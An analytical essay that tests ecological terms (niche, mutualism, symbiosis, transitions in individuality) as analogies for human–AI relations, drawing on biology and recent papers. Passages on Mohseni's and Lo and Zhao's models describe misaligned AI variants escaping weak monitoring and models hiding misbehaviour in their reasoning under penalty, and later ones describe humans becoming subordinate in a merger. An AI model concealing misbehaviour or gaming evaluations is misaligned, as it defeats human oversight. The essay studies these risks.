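# Ecological terms for human–AI relations: niche, adaptation, mutualism, parasitism and coexistence

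## What the ecological terms mean and how to test an analogy

Ecology is the study of how living things depend on their surroundings and on one another. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have borrowed much of its vocabulary. They describe AI systems as partners of the people who use them, as parasites on those people, as a rival population, as a sort of livestock, or as part of the habitat in which people now live. Some mean the comparison loosely and some almost literally, but either way the terms imply specific claims. Calling something a parasite implies that it harms a host, and saying that a population has a niche implies that it would die out beyond certain limits. To check whether such claims hold for software, we first need to know what the terms mean for living things.

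### Three senses of "niche"

The California thrasher, a brown, ground-feeding bird with a long curved bill, lives almost nowhere outside California. In *The Niche-Relationships of the California Thrasher* (1917), the zoologist Joseph Grinnell looked for the reason in the bird's surroundings. Temperature mattered most. North of San Francisco Bay, the thrasher keeps to warm, south-facing slopes and rarely enters the cooler vegetation next to them. Very dry country also seems to keep it out, though Grinnell thought this a minor factor. Within these climatic limits, it needs chaparral, a dense evergreen scrub that is open near the ground and closed just above.

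Grinnell attributed the limit to cover rather than food. The 82 stomachs examined held a mixed diet, 59 percent plant and 41 percent animal, and the bird's habit of raking through leaf litter with its bill ought to work as well on a forest floor or in a meadow. But a bird with short wings, strong legs and dull plumage escapes by running under bushes, so it needs bushes of the right shape. Grinnell used "niche" to mean a kind of place, the surroundings that a species requires.

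The English ecologist Charles Elton changed the meaning of "niche" from the place where an animal lives to the role it plays there. Hurlbert (1981) quotes his 1927 definition of an animal's niche as "its place in the biotic environment, its relations to food and enemies". For the thrasher, that means eating the beetles, ants and seeds under the scrub and hiding there from predators. A bird on another continent that fed and hid in the same way would have the same niche in Elton's sense.

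In *Concluding Remarks*, Hutchinson (1957) defined the niche mathematically. For any measurable condition, such as temperature or humidity, a species has a lowest and highest value at which it can survive and reproduce. If two conditions act independently, their limits enclose a rectangle on a graph. A third condition turns the rectangle into a box, and *n* conditions give a region in *n* dimensions. Every point in that region is a state of the environment in which the species could persist indefinitely. Hutchinson called the region the fundamental niche.

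A species seldom has its whole fundamental niche to itself. Its realised niche is the part that lies outside a competitor's fundamental niche, plus whatever part of the overlap it holds. One of Hutchinson's cases concerns two freshwater shrimps in the British Isles. One breeds two or three times as fast as the other and should eventually replace it in a stream that suits both. Biologists call this competitive exclusion. When two populations depend on the same limiting resource in the same way, one disappears. The slower breeder tolerates salt better, so it has a refuge in brackish water. Hutchinson acknowledged that competition doesn't fully explain the case, since the slower breeder is also missing from some suitable places where it has no rival.

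Grinnell's observations can be read the same way. He recorded California thrashers in the hot lowland zone at the southern foot of the San Gabriel Mountains, near Pasadena. On the desert slopes, where a related species called Leconte's thrasher occupies the desert floor, the California thrasher stays higher up in its own zone. Perhaps the lowland is part of the California thrasher's fundamental niche but not part of its realised niche where Leconte's thrasher lives. However, Grinnell did not name competition as the cause, and the dryness of the desert side could produce the same pattern. To find out, someone would have to remove Leconte's thrasher and see whether the California thrasher moves down.

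Together, the three senses define a niche as the conditions and resources that allow a population to persist, along with its role among other populations. Hutchinson acknowledged that his own version simplifies by treating all points inside the niche as equally good, assuming that every condition can be placed on a scale, and describing a single instant. Ecologists have never agreed on one meaning, and *No need for niches in new ecology* (Musters and de Snoo, 2025) proposes dropping the term from ecology.

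### Fitness, and three processes that share the name "adaptation"

Fitness is expected success in surviving and reproducing. A heritable trait that raises fitness tends to spread, and biologists call a trait an "adaptation" only if it spread for that reason. A biology textbook from Macmillan defines adaptations as "the products of natural selection". Fitness differs from welfare, which is how well a creature's life goes for it. For example, a couple who decide not to have children have a fitness of zero but may be very happy.

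Writers on AI also use "adaptation" to mean learning or design. Learning happens within one lifetime, as when a thrasher remembers which bushes bear fruit or a student discovers that a chatbot can outline an essay. What they learned disappears with them unless others pick it up. In design, engineers make the change, as when a company notices that its customers dislike long answers and builds the next version of its product to give shorter ones. Training a language model, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside the model until the output improves, is also more like learning and design than selection, because it changes one model and doesn't require a population of models to breed.

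Selection, design and learning lead to different expectations. A trait that spread by selection will tend to promote its own further spread, whether or not it benefits anyone else. A designed trait does what its engineers wanted, if they are competent, and they can quickly withdraw it. A learned habit may have no effect on anyone's reproduction. "Chatbots are adapting to us" is therefore a reason to worry about software that promotes its own spread only if "adapting" means selection, and the speaker would need evidence that selection is happening.

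In 1970, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three things such evidence has to show: members of a population differ in their traits, these differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in those traits. Philosophers of biology call a collection that meets these conditions a Darwinian population.

A small calculation shows why inheritance belongs on the list. Suppose half of a population carries trait A and has three offspring each, while the other half carries trait B and has two. If offspring inherit the trait, A's share rises from 50 percent to 60 after one generation, 69 after two and 98 after ten. If each newborn instead gets A or B by coin toss, A's share stays around 50 percent, even though carriers of A still have more offspring. Lewontin's conditions don't refer to genes or cells, so people can ask whether software, or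 text that users copy from one conversation to the next, satisfies them.

### Interactions by sign

Ecologists classify a relationship between two species by its effect on the fitness of each. A plus means a gain, a minus means a loss and a zero means no effect.

| Effect on each party | Name | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| + / + | Mutualism | A bee feeds on nectar and carries the plant's pollen |
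| + / 0 | Commensalism | An egret eats insects that grazing cattle stir up |
| + / − | Parasitism, predation | A tapeworm feeds in a gut; a thrasher eats a beetle |
| − / − | Competition | Two shrimps live off the same stream |

The other two boxes in the grid are amensalism (− / 0), in which one party is harmed and the other is unaffected, and neutralism (0 / 0).

Each sign in the grid represents the net effect of an interaction on a species, its gains minus its losses. Judith Bronstein's 1994 review, *Conditional outcomes in mutualistic interactions*, mentions a milkweed that uses up to 37 percent of the sugars it makes while flowering to produce nectar for its pollinators. The plant does better if it gets the same pollination with less nectar, and most pollinators leave a plant once they find richer nectar elsewhere. Biologists therefore treat mutualism as mutual exploitation that benefits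 both species, not as kindness. A plus sign also doesn't show whether a species needs its partner or merely benefits from it.

When someone calls a person and a chatbot mutualists, the two benefits are usually of different kinds, such as the person's convenience and the product's sales, and neither is fitness. The claim may still be true and interesting, but nobody can test it without first choosing a measure of benefit for each side.

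"Symbiosis" is the most troublesome term in the table because it has two meanings. The German botanist Anton de Bary introduced it in the nineteenth century for organisms that live in close physical association. As Bronstein notes, he meant it to apply whether they help, harm or do not affect each other, so a tapeworm and its host are symbionts. Many later writers narrowed the word to partnerships that benefit both sides, and both meanings are still in use. *Symbiotic relationships in environments of change* (Soares, 2024), a design thesis that applies the biological categories to AI, mixes the two. It counts parasitism as a form of symbiosis but then treats mutual interdependence as essential to symbiosis, although a tapeworm's host does not depend on the tapeworm. The term "human–AI symbiosis" implies that both sides benefit only if the narrower meaning is intended.

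### The same pair under different conditions

The same two species can move from one box of the table to another when conditions change. Mycorrhizal fungi, which live in and around the roots of plants, are an example. The fungus brings the plant phosphorus from the soil, and the plant gives the fungus part of the sugar it makes from sunlight. In poor soil, both benefit. When phosphorus is plentiful, the plant can get what it needs through its own roots but still has a fungus to feed. Bronstein reports that plants reduce or even eliminate the fungus when researchers add phosphorus, which suggests that the fungus then takes more from them than it provides. The change in the soil alone has moved the relation from mutualism towards parasitism. A 1997 review, *Functioning of mycorrhizal associations along the mutualism-parasitism continuum*, refers to this range in its title.

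Whether one species benefits another can depend on a third. In northern Arizona, ants guard treehoppers, small sap-sucking insects, and collect the sugary waste they excrete. The ecologists Cushman and Whitham, whose experiments Bronstein describes, kept ants off some plants and compared treehopper numbers with those on plants that had ants. In 1985 and 1987, the plants without ants had 54 to 68 percent fewer treehoppers. In 1986 the ants made no detectable difference, although ants were about as common as before. A jumping spider that eats treehoppers was rare that year, so the treehoppers needed little protection. In the years when ants helped, soft-bodied young treehoppers survived about 56 percent better with ants, while the armoured, mobile adults did equally well without them.

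Bronstein uses the term conditionality to mean that the costs, benefits and outcome of an interaction vary predictably with circumstances. She expected it to be strongest where the partners can live apart, where a third species is closely involved, and where the benefit depends on the number of partners. These predictions were untested in 1994. Hoeksema and Bruna (2015) wrote in *Context-dependent outcomes of mutualistic interactions* that in most mutualisms the two species do not always do better together. A claim about an interaction's sign is therefore incomplete unless it states the conditions. An average can even describe a situation that never occurs, as an average of the Arizona treehoppers' good and bad years would. Anyone who calls a chatbot a mutualist or a parasite has to specify which people it affects, what they are doing with it, and what alternatives they have.

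### Hesse's test

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse divided every analogy into three parts, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* illustrates by comparing a gas to a box of billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities, such as the fact that balls and molecules both have mass. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which balls have and molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the points still open, such as whether balls and molecules scatter off one another in the same way. These open points make an analogy useful because researchers can investigate them, though some may turn out not to match. Niels Bohr's model of the atom worked well for hydrogen, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how its open points failed for atoms with more than one electron.

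An analogy needs more than a number of matching points to support a conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an absurd example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", for swans, obeys the same logical rules as "is congruent with", for line segments, yet the fact that swans of one colour flock together is no reason to think that congruent lines do. Hesse therefore required the matching points to be causally linked, in the familiar case, to the further feature being inferred. She also rejected an analogy once the new case was found to lack an essential feature of the familiar one. Physicists had worked out much of the theory of heat by treating heat as a fluid, but on her view the comparison became unacceptable when they found that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

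Her causal rule is probably too strict. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and guessed from them that metal points would attract lightning too, though he knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to points. The philosopher Paul Bartha asks only for a clear connection in the familiar case between the known similarities and the new feature, and no known difference in the new case that would break that connection. Without such a check, a bad analogy can last a long time, since researchers may keep producing data that fit it.

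The analogy in "a chatbot occupies a niche" holds in some ways and fails in others. A chatbot needs electricity, computer chips and somebody willing to pay, and it stops running without them. It also has a place among other services, including some that supply it and some that threaten it. But thrashers persist by breeding, while a chatbot persists because a company keeps its servers on. The company can also rebuild the chatbot for a different use within months, while a bird can't change its bill. It is unclear whether two chatbots that need the same users can both last.

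The sentence adds little to "students use it for homework" if "niche" has Grinnell's or Elton's meaning. Hutchinson's sense adds a distinction between the tasks for which people would use a chatbot if they had nothing else and the tasks for which they use it when rivals are available. It also implies that if one chatbot disappears from a country, a rival should spread into those of its tasks that the rival could always have done, and into no others. An economist who spoke of substitutes would expect much the same, so the ecological term needs to add something more to be worth using. One possible addition, based on the shrimps, is the prediction that the weaker competitor should vanish from every use the two share and survive only in a refuge, meaning a use that the stronger one serves badly. That follows only if both draw on a resource too scarce for two. If people happily keep both programs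 open, and neither runs short of chips or money, the mechanism behind the prediction is missing and "niche" means no more than "use".

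## AI as a partner: the mutualism view

In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider hoped that people and computers would one day form a union as close as that of fig trees and wasps. Some fig trees can reproduce only if a single species of wasp pollinates them, and the wasp's larvae can feed only inside the tree's ovaries. Licklider thought no existing pairing of person and machine qualified. Machines that only extended an arm or an eye left all the initiative to the operator, while in heavily automated systems the remaining operators mostly did what engineers had failed to automate.

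Licklider's evidence that people needed such a partner was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He once spent hours converting six sets of measurements of how well people understand speech through noise, because no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise in the same way. Once he could compare the figures, he saw the answer in seconds. He admitted that one person was a poor sample. But he also noticed that clerical work did more than take up his time, because he had been choosing problems largely by whether the clerical work was feasible.

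He divided the labour accordingly. People would set goals, propose hypotheses, judge results and handle very unlikely events. Computers would turn hypotheses into models, test them against data, run simulations and plot graphs. A computer might also recommend a course of action, but its role would be "clearly secondary". The exchange also had to be quick, because a commander who sees a programmer tomorrow and waits until next week for a 47-second calculation would get the answer after the battle was over.

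Licklider did not expect the partnership to last forever. He thought it entirely possible that machines would eventually outdo the brain at most of what it does. A group studying Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military importance before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

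Licklider's comparison of people and computers to the fig tree and its wasp gives the mutualism view less support than it seems to. The tree and the wasp each supply what the other lacks, and Licklider made a good case that people and computers do too, since people are flexible while the computers of his day were fast, accurate and rigid. But every benefit he listed goes to people. The definition of symbiosis he quoted is de Bary's broad one, which includes parasites such as tapeworms, so only his choice of example implies that both sides gain.

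### Current versions of the view

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on human–AI collaboration, compares Licklider's idea of the computer as a colleague with two other views. The engineer Douglas Engelbart treated the computer as one component of a larger system that raises human capability. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman wants AI to be a reliable "supertool". Neither view is a claim of mutualism, because neither implies that the machine benefits.

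People who expect a lasting partnership often argue that AI will continue to need humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) rejects that expectation but collects examples of it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage over AI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson argued in 2022 that people keep their bargaining power if AI complements their work. As early as 1863, the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence would depend on ours.

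*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes "conditional mutualism under governance", in which people and AI systems develop together under institutions that keep the relation reciprocal and reversible. In the paper's simulations, governed mutualism scored well on an index of coexistence, with almost no domination. Too little or too much governance could lead to domination, persistently low benefit, or restricted development. The simulations show that the idea is coherent, but they are weak evidence about real institutions because the equations already assume that governance stabilises the relation.

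In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) take up Butler's conjecture and ask when selection among AI systems would favour those that help people. They conclude that dependence is not enough for this to happen. Biologists reached a similar conclusion about living partners, and their explanation of why some mutualisms last is the most useful idea the partner view can take from biology.

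### Why mutualisms don't always decay into exploitation

Rhizobia are soil bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the roots of peas, beans and other legumes. They convert ("fix") nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that the bacteria could otherwise use to multiply. Several strains usually infect one plant, and all of them benefit if it grows well. A strain that stopped fixing nitrogen would save that energy and still share the benefit, so its descendants should crowd out the others. Such strains exist and are common in some soils, but they have not taken over.

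Shared reproductive fate can protect a host. A symbiont that passes only from parent to offspring leaves descendants only if its host does, so harming the host also harms the symbiont's own line. At the extreme, the two can fuse into one organism, as the ancestors of mitochondria did with their hosts. Legumes lack this protection because, as *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis* explains, each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil rather than from its parent.

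A second protection is partner choice, or forming an association only with good partners. Legumes and rhizobia exchange chemical signals before the bacteria enter the root. However, bacteria that fix no nitrogen can acquire the genes for the right signals from other bacteria, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula*. New exploiters also appear far faster than plants can evolve responses to them, because rhizobia can divide within hours, while a legume's generation lasts months or years.

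Sanctions occur after the association has formed, when the host supplies less to a partner that delivers little, though a plant does this without intent. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* separates sanctions from partner choice and treats the evidence for sanctions as less clear than the evidence that plants prefer some strains. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues (2002) used mathematical models to argue against two other explanations of why bacteria fix nitrogen: that it feeds related bacteria in the nearby soil, and that it produces a bigger plant with more to give. In 2003, three of them and another biologist published an experiment on soybeans.

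The researchers needed bacteria that differed only in nitrogen fixation, and a mutant strain might grow badly for some other reason. So they used one ordinary strain and replaced the air around some nodules with argon and oxygen. With almost no nitrogen available, the bacteria in those nodules fixed about 1 percent of the normal amount. The researchers did this to whole plants, to half of a divided root system, and to single nodules, and compared each with nodules in a normal mixture of nitrogen and oxygen.

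Reproduction fell by about half in the bacteria kept from fixing nitrogen, although they should have multiplied faster if the plants had not responded. On the divided roots, the nodules in argon were lighter than those on the other half of the same plant, which suggests that the plant sent its resources selectively. The oxygen inside single treated nodules dropped within 48 hours, and the researchers think this is probably how the sanction works. A simple shortage of nitrogen is an unlikely explanation, because they calculated that even 1 percent of normal fixing would supply enough for the bacteria's own growth.

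In that experiment, each nodule held a single strain, so the results did not show whether a poor strain could go undetected among good ones. In *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*, Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues (2026) gave pea plants pairs of strains chosen from three that were genetically alike except in nitrogen fixation. One fixed nitrogen at the full rate, one at about 30 percent of that rate, and one not at all. Nodules with the 30 percent strain held fewer nitrogen-fixing cells when the plant also hosted the full-rate strain than when it hosted the non-fixing one, so the plant's response to a strain depends on the alternatives. When a nodule held both a fixing and a non-fixing strain, the plants sanctioned the whole nodule. After 28 days, the bacteria still able to reproduce were smaller in sanctioned nodules but no fewer, though an earlier study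 had found that their numbers fell sharply by day 56.

### Switching, retraining and payment by results

Switching providers is the closest AI users come to partner choice. The peas suggest that people will put up with a mediocre chatbot until a better one is available, which is unsurprising to anyone who has switched other services. The biology is more useful for thinking about the signals people use to choose. A fluent, agreeable chatbot may win a ten-minute comparison, but a student may need months to find out whether it has taught them anything. The choice may also belong to an employer or a school instead of the user. Customers can usually cancel only the whole product, and they may well keep paying if they like most of it, so a harmful feature can survive in a useful product. An idle strain of bacteria, by contrast, gains little from sharing a pea nodule, because the plant cuts off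 supplies to the whole nodule.

Lo and Zhao's model includes a stronger version of partner choice. They group AI systems into lineages that share the same model and infrastructure, and so can fail together. Each running copy either uses some of its resources to serve people or uses them all to replicate itself. After a failure, people decide which copies to restore. If they favour the ones that served them, helping people works as insurance for the lineage.

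An example with invented numbers shows how. In an ordinary year, each self-directed copy becomes three and each helpful copy becomes two. In one year out of ten, there is a failure instead, and people restore every helpful copy but only a tenth of the self-directed ones. Over ten years, an entirely self-directed lineage grows about 1,970-fold and an entirely helpful one grows 512-fold. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies are helpful each year grows about 2,960-fold. If people restored all copies at the same rate, the self-directed lineage would grow the most, because helpful copies multiply more slowly.

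Butler's conjecture overlooks the need for people to direct their support at the AI systems that help them. All AI systems may depend on people and benefit from a thriving human population, but a benefit that reaches every lineage gives the helpful one no advantage over its rivals. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours no helpfulness at all if support is targeted below a certain accuracy, or if AI systems become good enough at restoring themselves. Careful targeting also takes effort, and people who don't make that effort can still benefit when others do. The weak point in the mapping is the assumption that companies choose to restore the systems that helped people, since they might instead choose the ones that made money.

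Retraining a model or withdrawing it from sale resembles a sanction. Mohseni uses the word for any loss that monitors, developers or departing customers impose on a misaligned variant (one whose goals conflict with people's). In Mohseni's model, variants grow in proportion to the resources they keep. Suppose that an aligned variant leaves a fifth of its resources to people and a misaligned one leaves nothing. The misaligned variant spreads if its expected loss, the chance of detection multiplied by the fraction of its resources lost on detection, is less than a fifth. If monitors catch one in four misaligned variants and remove half of each one's resources, the expected loss is an eighth, so the misaligned variant spreads.

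A soybean can only select against a poor strain by reducing its numbers, whereas engineers can redesign the model itself. But the plant cuts the supply in response to its own lack of nitrogen. With a chatbot, the user suffers the harm and the developer decides whether to retrain the model, so the sanction protects users only if the developer finds out about the harm and has a reason to care. Tests can also mislead the developer. Lo and Zhao show that when evaluation is imperfect, heavy penalties can favour systems that merely appear compliant. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models concealed the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

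Contracts can imitate shared fate by tying a company's revenue to its users' success. For example, a school might pay a tutoring company only for pupils who pass an exam. Under a flat subscription, the company earns the same amount whether or not the pupil learns, until the pupil leaves. Even payment by results is a much weaker bond than that between a host and a symbiont it passes to its offspring, because a company that fails one pupil can find another, just as rhizobia can infect another plant. The company can also choose pupils who would have passed anyway, and exam results may differ from what the pupil has learned.

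### Are peaceful outcomes the norm?

Another argument for optimism is that powerful agents with different goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding each other or ignoring each other. This argument does not require AI to depend on people. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander near their young, perhaps because the wolves keep other predators away, while the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. People and jellyfish sometimes hurt each other, but people can swim elsewhere more easily than they can exterminate jellyfish. Most people never think about plankton. Greater capability would make it easier for an AI to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. On this view, capability alone is no reason to expect a worse mix of outcomes than in nature.

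This argument accepts that indifference can kill, as it does when people clear a rainforest without hostility to the animals in it. A bigger problem is that we mostly observe the relations that survived. If 100 pairs of species come into contact and one species soon dies out in 50 of those pairs, a naturalist who arrives a thousand years later finds only the other 50 pairs, still living side by side. The naturalist may conclude that contact is safe, although it wiped out a species in half of the cases.

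Partnerships can also end when the stronger side stops needing the weaker. Mohseni mentions *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism. Its ancestors had a mitochondrion, the structure that supplies energy in most complex cells, but lost it after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. Likewise, the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

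The step about capability is doubtful too. Easier destruction and easier avoidance cancel out only if both become easier at similar rates, and there is no reason given to expect that. Counting species also gives great weight to creatures that people never deal with, whereas AI systems already use land and electricity that people want. Mohseni accepts that an AI that took nothing from people could leave them as well off as before, but that would be coexistence without mutualism. An AI that outbid people for land and energy could leave them worse off without attacking anyone.

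A fair test would follow pairs of species from first contact and count every outcome, including extinctions. The examples show that different goals don't make destruction inevitable, but we can't use them to estimate how likely it is.

### What does a model gain?

In a mutualism, both sides benefit, and critics can reasonably ask what would count as a benefit to a language model. It doesn't eat or breed, and a conversation does not in itself change its weights. Rodrigues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI), Extended Phenotypes, and the Bio-Evolutionary Anthropocene Hypothesis*, treats AI systems as part of the extended human phenotype. The biologist Richard Dawkins used "extended phenotype" for the effects of genes beyond the body, such as a beaver's dam, which we don't call the beaver's partner. Rodrigues also points out that AI systems depend entirely on people, while people can live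 without AI.

When a company gets money and its customer gets help from a chatbot, both may be better off. But the customer's partner is then the company, and the chatbot is more like the nectar that a plant provides to a bee. "Human–AI mutualism" in this sense means trade between people and a company. The ecological comparison does suggest that the company, like Bronstein's milkweed, does best by providing no more than it must, but an economist would expect that too.

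One account of mutualism counts an AI's persistence and copying as its gains. Companies keep running the models that people use, make more copies of them and sometimes train new models on their output. Lo and Zhao treat these processes as reproduction. Mohseni instead defines the AI's gain as a payoff, based on how well it achieves the goals that its behaviour appears to serve. Neither measure requires the model to feel anything. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (2025) counts what the machine learns about its user and the user's surroundings as its gain. This is probably the weakest measure, since stored information doesn't benefit a program unless it leads to longer use, more copies or better performance.

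Copying is a defensible measure of an AI's gain if models meet Lewontin's three conditions, and it is closer to biological fitness than a company's profit is. But it makes the AI's gain almost automatic. Biologists compare how each species does with and without its partner, and a current model without people has no electricity and nobody to repair its servers. By that standard, every model in use gains from people, even one that wastes their time. Whether the relation is a mutualism therefore depends on whether the people benefit too. The number of copies doesn't show this, because a company may copy a chatbot that flatters its users as widely as one that teaches them algebra.

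## AI and humans as one evolving unit: the merger view

On the merger view, people and AI could become parts of a single unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. Biologists call the formation of such a unit a transition in individuality. This goes further than mutualism, in which partners such as a bee and the plant it pollinates may need each other but still leave their own descendants.

The complex cell, which makes up every animal, plant and fungus, came from one of these transitions. It began as an association between two microbes, an archaeon and a bacterium. The archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, and the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy. Both once reproduced independently, but now each leaves descendants only through the whole cell.

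The biologist David Queller called a transition egalitarian if it unites unrelated partners, as in the complex cell, and fraternal if it unites relatives. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* lists many-celled organisms and insect societies as fraternal. Relatives have less to fight over, but a clump of related cells needs a way to produce new clumps. Unrelated partners can already reproduce, but their offspring have to start inheriting both lineages together, as *Evolutionary Connectionism* explains. The partners in an egalitarian transition can still end up unequal, as in the case of the mitochondrion, which has lost most of its genes.

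### From tool to part of an individual

The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg applied this theory to people and AI in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), an opinion piece in PNAS. They imagine an AI system spread through institutions worldwide. It makes no copies of itself, but it advises people, learns from them and probably changes its own code in response. In time, people and the system might function as one individual, with selection acting on the whole. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) describes a possible division of labour, in which people supply energy and reproduction while AI handles information. It also lists early signs, such as AI's influence on people's choice of partner and career, and their growing reliance on it for memory and decisions.

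These signs are evidence of influence and dependence, not of a new individual. People also depend on electricity, but nobody thinks a family and its power station evolve as a unit. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), Rainey sets out what else would have to happen for a new individual to form. The two microbes behind the complex cell had separate origins, whereas people made AI. He calls a transition autogenic if it starts with something a lineage makes and then incorporates into its own reproduction.

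Most things that lineages make do not lead to such a transition. A duplicated gene may change how a cell works but remains part of it. Tools and language have altered human evolution without forming a new individual. Occasionally, a product does become a separate evolving population, as with the cancers that spread from one animal to another in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish. Rainey's closest precedent for an autogenic transition comes from laboratory microbes, in which mutant cells that exploited a simple group could also start new groups, much as eggs and sperm start new animals. But those cells were all relatives, so they are a limited guide to people and software.

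### Three routes to a merged lineage

People and AI can evolve as a unit only if the combination itself meets Lewontin's conditions. Combinations must vary, and the variations must be inherited and affect how often the combinations reproduce. Rainey considers three ways this might happen.

An AI system might persist for generations without reproducing, while engineers retrained it and carried the improvements into the next version. People would still vary and have children, but their success would depend more and more on how well they got on with the system. If one AI arranged most marriages and allocated most jobs, people whose temperament suited it might have more children, who might inherit that temperament. The AI would have changed human evolution, but nobody would inherit an AI, and the human–AI combination would not reproduce. Rainey thinks this route would come closest to a transition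 if institutions let people have children only in conjunction with particular AI systems, but even then it would fall short of full individuality. The 2025 article describes an AI of this kind. On Rainey's later analysis, such an AI could prepare the way for a new evolutionary individual but would not be enough to create one.

In a blog introduction to that article, Bownds mentions competition between cultures that have each combined with AI. Such cultures would provide the variation that a single worldwide system lacks, but they would not produce offspring. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), Rainey points out that human societies, unlike beehives, do not leave offspring societies that resemble them. One society can replace another, but only as grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels in parts of the United Kingdom.

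On the second route, AI systems reproduce, and their copies inherit variations that affect how widely they spread. Human lineages, which pass on genes, then evolve alongside AI lineages, which pass on code. The combination reproduces as a unit only if particular AI lineages stay with particular human ones. Otherwise the relation is at most a mutualism. Rainey expects the interests of the two lineages to conflict at times, so they would need something like the sanctions and partner choice that legumes use. He also acknowledges that it is hard to define reproduction when engineers design the copies.

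Rainey's clearest candidate is the third route, an AI that passes from parents to children. Suppose the law requires everyone to have a personal AI, and each child receives a copy of a parent's, including what it has learned from that parent. This wouldn't require altering human genes. Families would differ in their genes and their AI, children would inherit both, and each birth would produce a new combination resembling the parents'. If one family's AI gave better medical advice and more of the family's children survived, both that AI and the family's genes would become more common. Parents already do some of this when they hand down phones with their apps and subscriptions.

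A carpenter can hand down a hammer too, but Rainey replies that a hammer barely learns from its user, whereas an AI can learn and respond immediately, so people and AI should come to depend on each other much faster. That difference affects only how quickly the dependence develops. If every child had to inherit the family hammer, families and hammers would meet the same conditions, so his example depends mostly on the rule of inheritance.

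Rainey calls such a rule a scaffold, an outside arrangement that makes a combination reproduce before it can do so unaided. In an experiment included in his 2023 article, researchers put equal numbers of red and green fluorescent bacteria into each of 60 wells of a plastic plate, so that the wells looked yellow. Every 48 hours, they discarded half of the wells and used each of the others to start two new ones. The faster-growing green bacteria had taken over after 35 rounds when the researchers chose wells at random, but both colours survived when they kept the yellowest wells.

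The experiment shows that selection on a combination can override competition within it. However, the strains were genetically identical apart from their fluorescent proteins, and the mixture lasted because the researchers kept selecting for it. Rainey predicts that the bacteria would eventually evolve interactions that kept the mixture stable without this selection. A mathematical model supports his prediction, but *Individuality Through Ecology* notes that most work on scaffolding has concerned fraternal transitions, which join partners of the same kind, so there is little evidence on unlike partners.

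### Firms copied through AI

A combination of people and AI might also reproduce without anyone having a child. Businesses vary and compete, but they seldom produce new businesses that resemble them. Schönfeldt, in *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, attributes this to the cost of training people and transferring an organisation's structure. AI could lower that cost. For example, a clinic's AI system might hold its rules for hiring, training, scheduling and treatment. The owner could copy the system to another town, hire local staff and get a second clinic that works like the first. If clinics' routines vary and new clinics inherit them, the routines that lead to the most new clinics would become common. Rainey expects such firms to select, train and keep people according to how well they follow the AI's routines.

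In this example the whole firm reproduces, but its line of descent runs through the software, because the new staff come from the local labour market rather than from the first clinic. A young bean plant similarly picks up its bacteria from the soil. Firms could therefore evolve by selection without human and AI lineages merging. If firms evolve this way, routines that help a firm open branches should spread even if they make the branches worse places to work, which does not follow from the claim that firms will automate. Researchers could look for this effect in restaurant franchises, which already copy their manuals and recruit strangers.

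### The warning from mitochondria

Rainey argues that people would not necessarily control a merger with AI just because they made it. Once selection acts on the combination, it makes no difference which partner produced the other. Control could go to whichever partner was better placed to coordinate reproduction, development and the flow of information. People might then become essential but subordinate, as mitochondria are in cells.

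The comparison supports only one part of this warning, that partners in a transition can end up with very unequal roles. Neither microbe made the other, so the history of the cell can't show what happens to a partner that made the other one. That part of the warning rests on the general point that being the maker guarantees nothing, which is true but doesn't make subordination likely. Human makers can also foresee an arrangement and refuse it, which microbes could not do.

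Hochberg is less worried. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology quotes him as saying that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because many transitions that reduced autonomy led to more complex and stable forms of organisation. However, a stable organisation can still be bad for its members. Mitochondria are enormously numerous, but few people would give up as much autonomy to become so.

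### An individual without offspring

In *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?*, Jiejun Hu-Bolz and James Stovold use a definition of "individual" that doesn't require reproduction. It comes from *The information theory of individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2020), which defines individuals as aggregates that carry information from their past into their future. According to *A coarse-graining account of individuality*, the better a system's earlier state predicts its later state, the more of an individual it is. A user and a chatbot form an "aggregate individual" if together they carry information forward in this way.

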